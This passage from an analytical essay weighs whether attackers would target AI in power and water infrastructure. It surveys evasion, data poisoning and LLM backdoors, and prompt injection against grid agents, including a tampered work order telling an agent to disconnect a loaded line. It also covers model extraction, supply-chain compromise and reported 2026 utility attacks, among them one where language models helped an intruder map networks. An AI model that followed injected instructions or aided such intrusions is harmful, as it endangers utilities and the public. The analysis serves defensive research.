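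The market share at which Macs become worth attacking depends heavily on how well PCs are protected. If antivirus software stops a share a of attacks on PCs, the threshold is (1 − a)/(2 − a). Macs would need half the market if PCs had no antivirus, but if PCs had perfect antivirus, a single Mac would be a better target than all the PCs combined. So a product can become more attractive to attackers when a different product becomes more secure.

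In April 2012, a program called Flashback infected around 700,000 Macs. Macs then had only about 11% of the market, according to ;login:'s *Musings* (2012), well below the threshold in O'Donnell's prediction. In a Forbes article that MacSurfer reproduced, O'Donnell attributed this to antivirus software having become better than he had assumed. Andy Greenberg, who wrote the article, put a detection rate of 93% into the equation and got a threshold of 6.5%. But by his own account Apple had passed that level years earlier, so the corrected assumption made the prediction too early.

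Part of the problem is measuring market share. TUAW's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (2011) cites web traffic from February 2011 in which Macs accounted for 11.7% to 17.6% of visitors in the US, Canada and several European countries. By that measure, a few places had reached O'Donnell's threshold a year before Flashback. His 2008 article, quoted in ZDNet's *The slow and steady evolution of cross-platform malware*, also predicted less formally that widespread Mac malware would appear when 5% to 10% of internet users had Macs. This prediction was more accurate than the equation.

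O'Donnell admitted that he had simplified heavily. He left out the effort criminals need to learn a new operating system before they can switch to attacking it. He also treated every computer as equally valuable, though he pointed out that a system controlling Iranian centrifuges is worth far more to an attacker than "Grandma's PC".

That second simplification matters most for infrastructure, where targets are few and differ enormously in value. The model can't be used to work out what percentage of waterworks must adopt AI before attackers take an interest, and a single plant might be worth attacking if enough depended on it. The switching cost applies to AI as well, because a gang that relies on stolen passwords would have to learn how to corrupt a forecasting model. The comparison between targets still holds for infrastructure. If utilities tighten their ordinary security but neglect their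 AI, the AI could become a relatively more attractive target even if they rely on it no more than before.

### When a model's decision is worth money

For more than twenty years, spammers have attacked machine-learning models for profit. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) traces the first formal description of such attacks to 2004, when researchers studied how spammers got their messages past filters. The spammers added innocent text or replaced suspicious words with harmless synonyms. These are evasion attacks, which alter a model's input so that it gives a wrong output.

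Each spam message is worth very little. Suppose a spammer sends ten million advertisements and makes one $20 sale for every 100,000 that reach an inbox. If the filter stops 99% of them, the mailing earns $20. If rewording gets 10% of them through, it earns $200. The extra $180 is a small gain, but the rewording costs almost nothing, the spammer can repeat it every day, and the risk of arrest is small. Because C and E are so low, even a small G is enough to make the attack worthwhile.

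Spammers also gain from reliance, but in a different way from the attacker in the extortion example. They want to avoid an obvious breakdown of the spam filter, because its owners would then repair or replace it. The filter is worth deceiving because mail companies let it decide what people see. Any model whose output releases a payment or grants permission is worth deceiving for the same reason.

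Finlayson and colleagues apply this reasoning to American health insurance. Insurers process billions of claims a year, and trillions of dollars depend on which ones they approve. Doctors and hospitals want to be paid as much as possible. Insurers want to pay as little as possible, and they check claims with automated fraud detectors that increasingly depend on machine learning. Anyone who can change a detector's output can therefore change what insurers pay, and the people who write the claims control its input.

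Many of them already shape those inputs. The article says that upcoding, or billing for a more expensive service than the one performed, is rampant, and it puts medical fraud as a whole at $250 billion. It also gives an example that falls short of fraud. The Endocrine Society, a professional body, advised doctors not to bill for "metabolic syndrome" in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse the combination. It advised them to list the conditions that make up the syndrome instead, such as high blood pressure. Every code on the claim would be true, but the doctor would have chosen them to get the insurer to pay.

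Finlayson and colleagues expect an escalation from there. Suppose an insurer pays to remove a mole only if a model classifies a photograph of it as cancerous. A dishonest clinic might first send in photographs of other patients' moles. Once the insurer checked whose mole it was, the clinic would have a reason to alter the correct patient's photograph too slightly for anyone to see. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) had already used such changes to fool three classifiers they had built, for eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer. The classification of one harmless mole changed from more than 99% "benign" to 100% "malignant".

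Some attackers may want to help a patient rather than make money. The 2019 article describes a hypothetical doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid painkiller and picks phrases for the medical record that will satisfy the insurer's risk model. It also describes how a company might alter images from a drug trial if regulators let an algorithm judge whether patients improved. The company could gain a lot of money, since the 2018 paper cites a median revenue of $1.67 billion for individual cancer drugs four years after approval.

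The argument is weakest where it moves from ordinary gaming to attacks on the model itself. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had yet found an advanced attack of this kind in health care. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025), which reports manipulating language models into giving dangerous medical advice, still states that drug companies and health-care providers "could" exploit such techniques. One explanation is that the old methods work well enough, so a clinic that can easily upcode has little reason to alter photographs.

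AI probably doesn't raise the gain from any single claim either. An insurer pays the same amount for a mole removal whether a model or a person approved it, and fraud flourished when people did all the checking. But AI does change how often a trick can be repeated. Two human reviewers may disagree about the same claim, and one of them may grow suspicious, but an unchanged model will usually treat similar inputs alike until somebody notices the pattern. A trick that earns a clinic an extra $300 per claim brings in $300,000 if it works on a thousand claims.

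AI may also reduce the expected penalty. Specialists often disagree about borderline images, so an investigator may be unable to prove that a diagnosis was wrong. Finlayson and colleagues note that just rotating a photograph can change a model's answer, and a dermatologist could in theory hold the camera at any angle.

The same incentive could arise wherever an infrastructure operator uses a model to decide who gets paid. For example, a grid operator might use AI to estimate how much spare capacity each power station can offer, and pay the owners accordingly. An owner who learns which readings raise the estimate has a reason to distort them. The owner wouldn't need to break into any system, because supplying the readings is already the owner's responsibility.

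## How AI components can be attacked

The power-station owner in the last example could mislead a model just by supplying false readings. Other attacks on AI components require access to training data, to the text a language model reads, or to a supplier. The third premise, that attacking the AI is easy enough to be worthwhile, depends partly on how hard that access is to get.

### False readings in conventional software

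Researchers were studying false data in power grids well before operators had much AI. A control centre cannot measure everything in its grid, so it uses state estimation, which combines meter readings with a model of the network to estimate voltages and power flows throughout. Because meters sometimes fail, the software also checks the readings against each other. Engineers assume that

z = Hx + e

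where z is the list of meter readings, x is the true state of the grid, H is a matrix describing how the network turns that state into readings, and e is the meters' ordinary error. If x̂ is the estimated state, then Hx̂ is what the meters should have read. The check raises an alert when the overall mismatch, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold.

*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) proved that a check for whether a grid's meter readings agree will miss false readings that are consistent with one another. Suppose one meter shows 60 megawatts (MW) arriving at a junction, and two others show 40 MW and 20 MW leaving it. If an attacker changes only the 40 to 50, the readings no longer add up, but if the attacker also changes the 60 to 70, they add up again and the check finds nothing wrong.

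Liu and colleagues then simulated the attack on five standard test grids. The largest had 1,122 meters, and in most cases an attacker who controlled ten of them could introduce a chosen error into one estimated value. But the attacker also had to alter the readings before the software used them and know how the grid was configured. The researchers acknowledged that the configuration is generally hard to find out. The study used a simplified, linear model of power flow.

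The check failed because engineers had designed it for accidental faults, which rarely agree with each other so closely. A utility therefore can't avoid false-data attacks by not using AI. Machine learning adds a dependence on training data, and often on a model that somebody else built, which gives an attacker more places to interfere.

### The access each attack needs

Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, list eleven kinds of access that an attacker might have. They range from control of everything used to train and run a model to the ability to change what a single sensor measures. The main attacks need different kinds:

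| Attack | What the attacker must reach | Property that fails | Infrastructure uses exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The model's current input, such as a sensor or weather feed | Integrity | Demand forecasts, fault and intrusion detectors, learned controllers |
| Data poisoning | The data from which the model learns | Integrity, or availability if outputs become useless | Models that retrain on operating data, language models |
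| Prompt injection | Text that a language model reads | Integrity, often confidentiality | Control-room assistants, maintenance and network agents |
| Model extraction | The model's answers to many questions | Confidentiality | Forecasting and detection services in the cloud |
| Supply-chain compromise | A supplier of data, models or software | Any of the three | Devices with built-in models, suppliers' assistants |

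### Evasion

An attacker who uses evasion, as the spammers did, wants the change to the input to be small enough to escape notice but to cause as large an error as possible. In mathematical form, the attacker looks for the change δ that will

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Here x is the true input, f is the model, y is the correct answer and L measures how wrong the output is. The attacker can change each number in the input by at most ε. Developers train a model by adjusting f to make L small. The attacker solves the same kind of problem, but keeps f fixed and changes the input to make L large.

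Small changes to a model's inputs can have a large effect on its output because they add up. Suppose a simple model forecasts electricity demand from 24 hourly temperatures, and each degree in each hour adds 5 MW to the forecast. If an attacker raises every temperature by two degrees, the forecast rises by 24 × 2 × 5 = 240 MW, although no single temperature looks strange. In a neural network, the effect of each input depends on the others, so an attacker has to search for a harmful change and may not find the worst one.

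Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, tested evasion attacks on forecasts of Swiss electricity demand. They trained three kinds of neural network on about two years of hourly demand and weather data. The attacker did not know the model's internal settings and could alter only the temperatures supplied by an outside weather service. In one version of the experiment, the attacker had historical data for building a substitute model. In the other, the attacker could query the real model a limited number of times.

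The three models' average error was between 1.5% and 1.7% with correct temperatures, and between 9% and 13% when the attacker could change each temperature by up to 4°F. Even changes of at most 1°F moved some hourly forecasts by more than 500 MW, in a country whose demand was usually between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. Part of the error does not come from a weakness in machine learning, because any good forecaster should predict more heating if it receives a colder weather forecast.

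Forecasts that were too high led the simulated grid operator to run more generators than it needed, which cost money, while forecasts that were too low left it short of power. The operator had to cut off some customers on 19 of 70 simulated days in one version of the attack and on 22 in the other.

Those numbers are probably too high for a real grid. The simulation had seven generators, no transmission limits and a reserve of only 3% of forecast demand. A real operator who saw demand running above the forecast in the morning might start another power station or buy power from a neighbour before the evening peak. The attacker also had an advantage in the first version of the attack, because the substitute model was trained on exactly the same data as the real one. Chen and colleagues note that the attack could be less effective with different or less data.

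Newer research examines attacks on time-series foundation models, which developers train on huge collections of past measurements so that customers can use them with little or no further training. Google trained TimesFM, for example, on 100 billion data points. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) defines an attack on these models much as above, as a small change to past values that causes a large change in the forecast. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) applies such attacks to TimesFM and two other forecasters, using data on electricity load, generation and consumption.

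Some attacks need less access than the one on Swiss demand. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) considers a virtual power plant, a group of small generators and batteries that trades as a single power station. False readings from a meter at the edge of the network can bias a local forecast and lead the group to make bad trades. The attacker might own the building where the meter is.

A false forecast could also do harm after a blackout, when an operator reconnects neighbourhoods a few at a time. If the demand forecast for one neighbourhood is too low, reconnecting it might overload the generators that have just restarted. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) models how an attack on forecasting affects this process. The modelled attacker knows nothing about the forecasting algorithm but can query it. The paper considers this realistic because more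 forecasting now runs on cloud platforms that outsiders can query without breaking into the utility's network.

False sensor readings can mislead both detectors and controllers, but the consequences differ. A burst water main normally causes a drop in pressure, and an evasion attack would try to make the readings look normal to the detector while the main kept leaking. A learned controller chooses a pump's speed directly from sensor readings, so false readings would change the speed immediately. How much an attacker can affect either one also depends on the equipment around it, such as a second pressure gauge that the attacker can't reach.

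### Data poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, so that it later produces wrong outputs even when its inputs are correct. The effect can outlast the attacker's access. If a criminal falsifies a weather feed for one evening, the forecasts recover once the feed is correct again, but if the false readings get into the training data, the model may stay wrong until engineers find those readings and retrain it.

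Bitton and colleagues point out that models in real use need frequent retraining on fresh data because conditions change. Each round gives an attacker another chance to corrupt the training data. If a waterworks retrains its leak detector every month on the latest readings, and an attacker has falsified a month of them, the detector might learn to treat the flow from a leaking main as normal. Operators usually check new data before training on it, but as with state estimation, a check for broken sensors may miss false readings made to look plausible.

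A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger, and the testers don't know what the trigger is.

Language models learn from vast amounts of public web text. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of this training data to poison a model, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and put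 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish when its input contained the trigger phrase. It did not work reliably in any model with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked at every model size with 250. Its success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

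This attack falls far short of hijacking a utility's model, because the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish on cue. That would be a nuisance in a control room but would not steer anyone towards a dangerous action. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that earlier research found backdoors that bypass safety training or corrupt computer code harder to create. The researchers also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant.

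An attacker would also have to get the poisoned pages into the developer's training data and later get the trigger into the input of the utility's copy of the model. Anthropic considers access to training data a bigger obstacle than the number of documents, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could always make that page longer. The result also concerns language models, while a demand forecaster that learns from a utility's own meters has no web pages in its training data.

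The study's smaller experiments on fine-tuning are closer to a utility's situation. In fine-tuning, a developer gives a finished model extra training for a particular job. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. So a utility that fine-tunes an assistant on its repair records can't count on a large collection to dilute a few malicious ones. Someone would still have to insert those records, and Souly and colleagues note that there is less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to poison the web. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched a model's language from English to German.

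### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them. The attacker does not need access to the model or its training data, and only has to write something the model will read. At a utility, that text could be a supplier's manual, a maintenance ticket or a note attached to an alarm.

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) gives the example of a tampered work order that tells an agent to disconnect a heavily loaded power line to clear a diagnostic code. The resulting command is correctly formed and names a real line, so software that checks only the format would accept it. But disconnecting the line could overload others or cut off part of the grid.

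Security engineers have dealt with a similar problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types a database command into a website box meant for a name or address, and the database runs it. Websites can prevent this by sending their own command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in the agency's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that this cure may never be available for language models. A language model receives its developer's instructions and any outside documents as one stream of text, and it repeatedly predicts what comes next. Nothing inside it separates instructions from data. Developers can train a model to prioritize some text, or mark the outside material, but in his view this overlays a distinction on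 a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two".

He therefore prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its privileges. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". Designers should assume that an attacker may be able to use any tool the model can use. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice.

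His argument is about how current models work, and he presents it as very likely, not proven. A different design might one day keep instructions and data apart. The argument also doesn't imply that every injection succeeds, or that a successful one must do harm. An attacker can do much less with a model that can only draft a report for an engineer than with one that can open a circuit breaker.

Measured success rates vary widely. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests AI agents that help run computer networks by placing malicious instructions in the operational records they read. Without defences, the agents chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of trials. Warnings and markings in the prompt lowered the rate to between 18% and 26%, and having a language model screen the material first lowered it to 10%. The remaining failures are consistent with the NCSC argument, because each of these defences still relies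 on a language model to recognise the attack. A fixed rule outside the model that required trusted authorisation for an action let no unsafe actions through.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tests attacks that plant instructions in industrial documents that language models use for six tasks, including predictive maintenance, procurement and quality inspection. Of 3,000 attempts, 1,953 (65.1%) succeeded. Attempts to falsify the result were the most successful kind in every task and worked 97% of the time in predictive maintenance. A maintenance team that relied on such a system could receive a report that a failing generator was healthy.

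*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports much lower success rates from a public competition. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to manipulate agents built on 13 leading models, and 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack had to manipulate the agent and leave no sign in the answer that the user saw. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant.

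These percentages measure different things. The competition counted every attempt, including those made while people were still learning what worked, whereas a benchmark usually repeats a prepared set of attacks. The tasks and models differed too. A low success rate per attempt may also offer little protection if an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But an attacker who has to tamper with a supplier's manual may get only one or two attempts.

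Some agents keep notes from one session to the next, so an injected instruction can remain after the document that contained it is gone. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) measures how often attackers can plant such notes. For instructions meant to hijack a system or misuse its resources, the rate ranged from 0.9% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 to 36.3% for DeepSeek-v4, with 750 trials per model. In a control room, an agent might save a false claim about a valve from a document it reads on Monday and use it on Friday, when nobody would think to check Monday's documents.

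Language-model agents for power grids exist at least as research systems. Rafy lists five, four of which can take actions, while the fifth only answers questions. For three of those four, the published descriptions mention no explicit check of how an action would affect the grid before the agent takes it. This evidence doesn't establish that any utility has given such agents control of equipment.

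Rafy states that his experiment tested a safety check rather than an agent, using a random generator instead of a language model. He set the generator to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time, so the unsafe proposals in 421 of 500 attack trials (84.2%) reflect that setting and don't measure how vulnerable a language model is. *SiLR* (2026) attacked a working agent that proposes settings for a physical system and whose actions were also checked. None of the 60 attack episodes succeeded, but this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

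### Model extraction

In model extraction, an attacker queries a model many times and uses the answers to build a working copy. The attack first compromises confidentiality, while the model keeps running normally. Cloud forecasting and detection services are the most exposed because they are built to answer outside queries. Bitton and colleagues distinguish attackers who see only a model's decision from those who also see its confidence. A detector that returns "62% likely to be an intrusion" reveals more than one that returns "no alert".

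The copy may be worth money to a competitor, but for infrastructure the main danger is that an attacker could privately test thousands of altered inputs on it without any of the failures appearing in the operator's logs. The Swiss forecasting experiment supports this concern, since inputs designed against a substitute model also misled the real one. But Chen and colleagues built their substitute from historical data rather than from the real model's answers, so the experiment doesn't show that a good copy is easy to extract. If the operator uses a publicly available model, the attacker can obtain the same one without extracting anything.

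### Compromise of the model supply chain

An attacker can also reach a model before the operator receives it. Thapa and colleagues take the AI supply chain to include everything needed to build and run a system, such as training data, the people or software that label it, the finished model file, documents the system consults, cloud services, hardware and updates. An attacker who compromises any of these may not need access to the plant. The attack can break confidentiality, integrity or availability, depending on what the attacker changes.

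Suppose a manufacturer sells pump controllers with a built-in model that flags unusual vibration. An intruder at the manufacturer replaces the model in the next update with one that ignores a particular fault. A waterworks that uses the controllers installs the update because it comes from the right company through the usual channel. The intruder doesn't need to solve an optimisation problem or find a weakness in machine learning, because they can replace the model itself.

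Attackers also target suppliers of ordinary software, but a model is harder to inspect. It consists mostly of numbers, so an engineer can't read it line by line to find an equipment fault it has been trained to ignore. Testing helps only if the tests include that fault. The operator may also have to trust several companies it has never dealt with. For example, a pump manufacturer could have adapted one developer's model using data from another.

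### What laboratory results leave out

Thapa and colleagues find a mismatch between AI security research and the conditions in which infrastructure operators work. Studies often assume a model that the researcher can examine, a controlled test environment and an attacker with fixed abilities. Operators run equipment continuously and have few opportunities to stop and test it. They also use old machines alongside new ones and rely on suppliers' models that they can't inspect. The mismatch can make an attack look easier or harder than it would be in a plant.

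Sensors are the first obstacle to using an attack that works on stored data against a real plant. In an evasion experiment, the researcher changes numbers in a file, but an attacker at a waterworks would have to alter the physical process, the sensor or the signal on its way to the model, and do it at the right moment. Noise might spoil a carefully chosen change, and another sensor might contradict it. But noise also helps the attacker, because an operator used to erratic readings may not question a few more.

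The plant's physical limits also restrict what a wrong output can do. A pump can't exceed its maximum speed whatever the model outputs, and a full tank gives staff hours to correct a bad schedule. Rafy's simulation omits most of this. It uses a small test grid with invented line limits, and each trial tests a single action at a single moment, so it can't show whether later actions would repair the damage or add to it. Real equipment can also add risk, since a command that is harmless in good conditions might break a pump that is overdue for maintenance.

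Few of these experiments include a human operator. An experienced operator might reject an absurd forecast in seconds, making the measured error irrelevant. But a forecast that is wrong by 9% may not look absurd, and automation bias could lead a tired operator to accept it. Testing this would require operators to work in a realistic control room where some false outputs are mixed in with many correct ones.

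Most plants also have alarms and automatic shutdowns that do not depend on AI. An experiment that ends when the model gives a wrong output doesn't show whether any of them would have responded. That depends partly on which sensors they use. If the high-water alarm on a tank uses the same level sensor as the AI, one false reading can keep the alarm from sounding and cause the model to give a wrong output. A separate float switch would still go off when the water reached it.

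## Whether attackers would choose the AI over easier routes

An attacker who can fool a plant's AI model may not need to. If a default password opens the controller that runs a pump, the attacker can change the pump's speed without involving the AI. The third premise therefore holds only if attacking the AI is more worthwhile than an ordinary break-in at the same plant.

### The case against attacking the model

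Much of the research on evasion assumes an attacker who can compute gradients. A gradient measures how much a model's error changes when each input changes slightly, which shows the attacker which inputs to alter and in which direction. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that actual attackers use simple tactics against systems built on machine learning, and that this is why security staff have not prioritised defences against gradient-based attacks. The paper calls for researchers to describe an attacker partly by what the attack would cost.

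Gradients are especially hard to obtain for an intrusion detector. An outsider can't see inside the model and usually can't send it test inputs, and the features of network traffic depend on one another, so changing one tends to disturb others. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) lists these obstacles and repeats a finding by Apruzzese and colleagues that there was no concrete evidence of any real attacker using gradients to evade such a detector. But it also describes simple changes made with no knowledge of the model as the most practical attacks and "trivially easy to generate". The evidence for doubting that attackers would target AI therefore mostly concerns attacks that are hard to carry out. Spammers who swap one word for another are also attacking a model, with almost no effort.

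Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, ask what else must have gone wrong in an organisation before an attack on its model can begin. They examine a published attack on hospital software that flags improper access to patients' records. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, makes a series of harmless-looking requests to hide the one that matters. These cover requests succeeded 100% of the time if the attacker knew the whole week's log of about 82,500 requests, and 25% of the time if the attacker knew only part of it. Even 30% of the log is nearly 25,000 requests, whereas a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 in a week. Someone in the IT department might be able to see the rest, but that person could bypass the detector.

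The economics of mass attacks support the same conclusion. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) tries to explain why most internet users come to no harm each year despite poor security. It argues that an attacker who targets millions of people must profit on average. A trick that would work on only a few of them, such as guessing that a customer's bank password is their dog's name, may not earn enough to justify the effort spent on the rest.

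Suppose, using invented numbers, that finding out the name of one person's dog costs a criminal $1 of effort, that one person in 5,000 uses their dog's name as a bank password, and that each such account yields $1,000. Finding a million names costs $1 million and brings in $200,000. The 200 vulnerable customers are safe because the criminal can't tell in advance who they are.

A gang that wants to extort money from a hundred waterworks would have to learn how each plant's model uses its data before it could corrupt the plants' forecasts. A program that tries default passwords is an easier route, because it can be used on every controller of the same make. But this applies only to attackers who don't mind which victims they get. A government that wants to shut one particular port can spend a great deal on studying it.

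### When a robust model is worth its cost

Defenders also have to choose whether to use a robust model, one that is hard to fool. Robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, so an operator who uses one accepts more everyday mistakes in return for fewer successful attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) analyses when that trade is worthwhile.

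Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and q the share of inputs that come from an attacker. An ordinary error costs cₙ and an error caused by an attack costs cₐ. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model errs no more often on attacks than on anything else. The two models then cost the same when

cₙ(1 − q)(1 − A) + cₐq = (1 − A + z)(cₙ(1 − q) + cₐq).

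The left side is the expected cost of errors per decision with the ordinary model, and the right side is the expected cost with the robust one. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

z = Aqcₐ / (cₙ(1 − q) + cₐq).

If both kinds of error cost the same, this reduces to z = Aq. Raff and colleagues give the example of a model that is 95% accurate and receives 1% of its inputs from attackers. A robust replacement would have to be at least 94.05% accurate, so it could lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. They estimate that training it would also take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, and they conclude that most companies should not build one.

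They concede that it is unrealistic to assume an error caused by an attack costs the same as an ordinary one. A bank that approves a bad loan to an ordinary borrower may recover the money in court, but a thief will have moved it abroad. If the error caused by an attack costs ten times as much, the acceptable loss of accuracy in their example rises from 0.95 to 8.7 percentage points.

Attacks on infrastructure may be very rare and very costly. Take a hypothetical model that makes one decision a day, is 95% accurate and faces an attack once in ten years. If an error caused by an attack cost the same as an ordinary error, making the model robust would be worth losing only 0.026 percentage points of accuracy. Losing a full point would be worthwhile only if the error caused by the attack cost at least about 39 times as much as an ordinary one. The difference could easily be that large for a grid,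 where an ordinary error might mean buying some expensive electricity and an attack might mean a blackout.

The calculation is weakest at q. Nobody has good figures for how often attackers target models, so Raff and colleagues rely on their own judgement. They rate evasion as realistic when the attacker can query the model or knows something about it. They expect it more often against fraud detectors, which take input from strangers, than against models that a company uses internally. A utility's model for forecasting maintenance would be among the safer ones.

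Some researchers call poisoning unrealistic, partly because an attacker who has to change a lot of data would do better to spend the effort elsewhere. That reason is weaker for language models, because a later experiment planted a backdoor with 250 documents, though getting the documents into the training data is still difficult.

Some researchers call attacks that require full knowledge of a model impractical, because anyone with that much access probably has an easier way to do harm. For example, a criminal who could secretly alter a hospital scan to show cancer could more easily alter the written record.

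The model is also about when a robust AI model is worth buying, which is a different question from the third premise. An AI component can be worth attacking even if robust training is a poor way to defend it.

### The attacks of 2026

Recent attacks on water and power systems are better evidence of what attackers choose. The easy route was already in use in 2023, when attackers affiliated with Iran took over a controller at a Pennsylvania water facility. CISA believed they probably got in through poor password security and a connection to the open internet, according to Help Net Security's *CISA urges water facilities to secure their Unitronics PLCs* (2023). The staff noticed at once and switched to manual operation.

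At least 30 cyber incidents hit water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July 2026 (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked*). Within days, officials were investigating attacks on water and wastewater systems in at least seven states (Global News, *Cyberattacks on water systems are growing in the U.S*, 2026). The attackers changed the water pressure in some towns, where officials advised people to boil their water as a precaution (Sabin, Axios, *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, 2026).

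According to TechTarget, Waterfall counted 57 attacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, and Minnesota had more than half that many incidents in two days. Many of the Minnesota incidents may have had no physical effect, however.

Investigators looked into whether Iran was responsible, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026). By 19 August, federal officials had not formally blamed Iran, and President Trump had said he did not believe it was involved. In November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that Iranian government groups and pro-Iranian criminals had targeted American water, energy and other networks since the conflict with Iran began early in the year. His testimony, as described in Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems*,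 was about Iranian activity in general and did not establish who attacked the Minnesota water systems.

On 19 August, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy (DOE) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned of an active threat to a widely used family of Siemens controllers. Their advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), describes attackers who search for controllers that are reachable from the internet and have outdated software or weak or default login settings. The attackers then use AI-written scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, to read and change data in the controllers. The agencies judge that the attackers are probably exploring their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. The advisory does not identify the attackers. Although they used AI, they targeted conventional controllers.

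Sabin reports that the device in the warning had played a key role in the attacks on water systems. This suggests that AI may have helped those attackers too, but it doesn't show which scripts they used in each town.

The British case is the least certain. Sabin cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers broke into a power plant, which then shut down for four days without affecting the national electricity supply. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, which sells security for industrial systems, had "medium confidence" that the same group was behind the British and American attacks. He also said that the type of plant and the devices the hackers reached were still unknown. Without those details, it is unclear whether AI played any part.

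The use of AI is much better documented in Mexico, where an unidentified attacker broke into several government organisations in 2025 and 2026, including a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos and Gambit Security found that the attacker had used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to explore networks, write tools and move between office computers, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*. Claude identified a supervisory platform connected to the OT network as a potentially critical target. The attacker failed to get from the office network into OT, and Dragos found no sign that any operational systems had been compromised.

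These four cases support the sceptics, because none of them, as reported, involved fooling or corrupting an AI component that a utility depended on. Where investigators have established how attackers used AI, it helped them attack ordinary computers and controllers. The Monterrey attacker had access to two companies' language models and still used publicly known methods.

### If the easier routes close

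Attackers could come to prefer targeting the AI if utilities fixed their passwords and took their controllers off the internet. In an invented example, breaking into a plant costs $20,000 and corrupting its scheduling model costs $150,000. If better security raises the cost of the break-in to $300,000, the model becomes the cheaper route, even though it is as hard to attack as before. O'Donnell described the same effect for Macs.

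If one plant closed its easy routes, a criminal gang would probably move to another that still had a default password, and there seem to be plenty of those. In 2023 CISA urged water operators to change default passwords and disconnect their controllers from the internet, and in 2026 agencies were giving much the same advice about a different manufacturer's equipment. Help Net Security noted that many water utilities have no security staff for their operational technology. So closing easy routes matters most for well-defended operators, such as large banks, and for attackers who want one particular victim.

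### Attacks that begin with a break-in

An attacker can combine an ordinary break-in with an attack on AI, although the sceptical argument treats them as alternatives. Eykholt and colleagues point out that evasion and poisoning come in the middle of a longer attack, after the attacker has gained access. An attacker with a stolen office password might be able to edit the records that feed a demand forecast but not reach any controllers. For that attacker, the AI may be the easiest way to affect the physical process.

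The attacker might also prefer an attack that is harder to notice. Directly changing a pump's speed sets off alarms, and staff can switch to manual control, as they did in Pennsylvania. A forecast that is slightly wrong every day could cost the operator money for months. The trader who profits from bad electricity forecasts would need this kind of attack, but it would be of little use to a government that wants to show it can cause a blackout.

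For the power-station owner who supplies the readings, or the clinic that writes its own claims, a break-in would be harder and riskier than manipulating the model. The argument that attackers take the easiest route therefore supports the third premise in these cases.

### Agents as a way in

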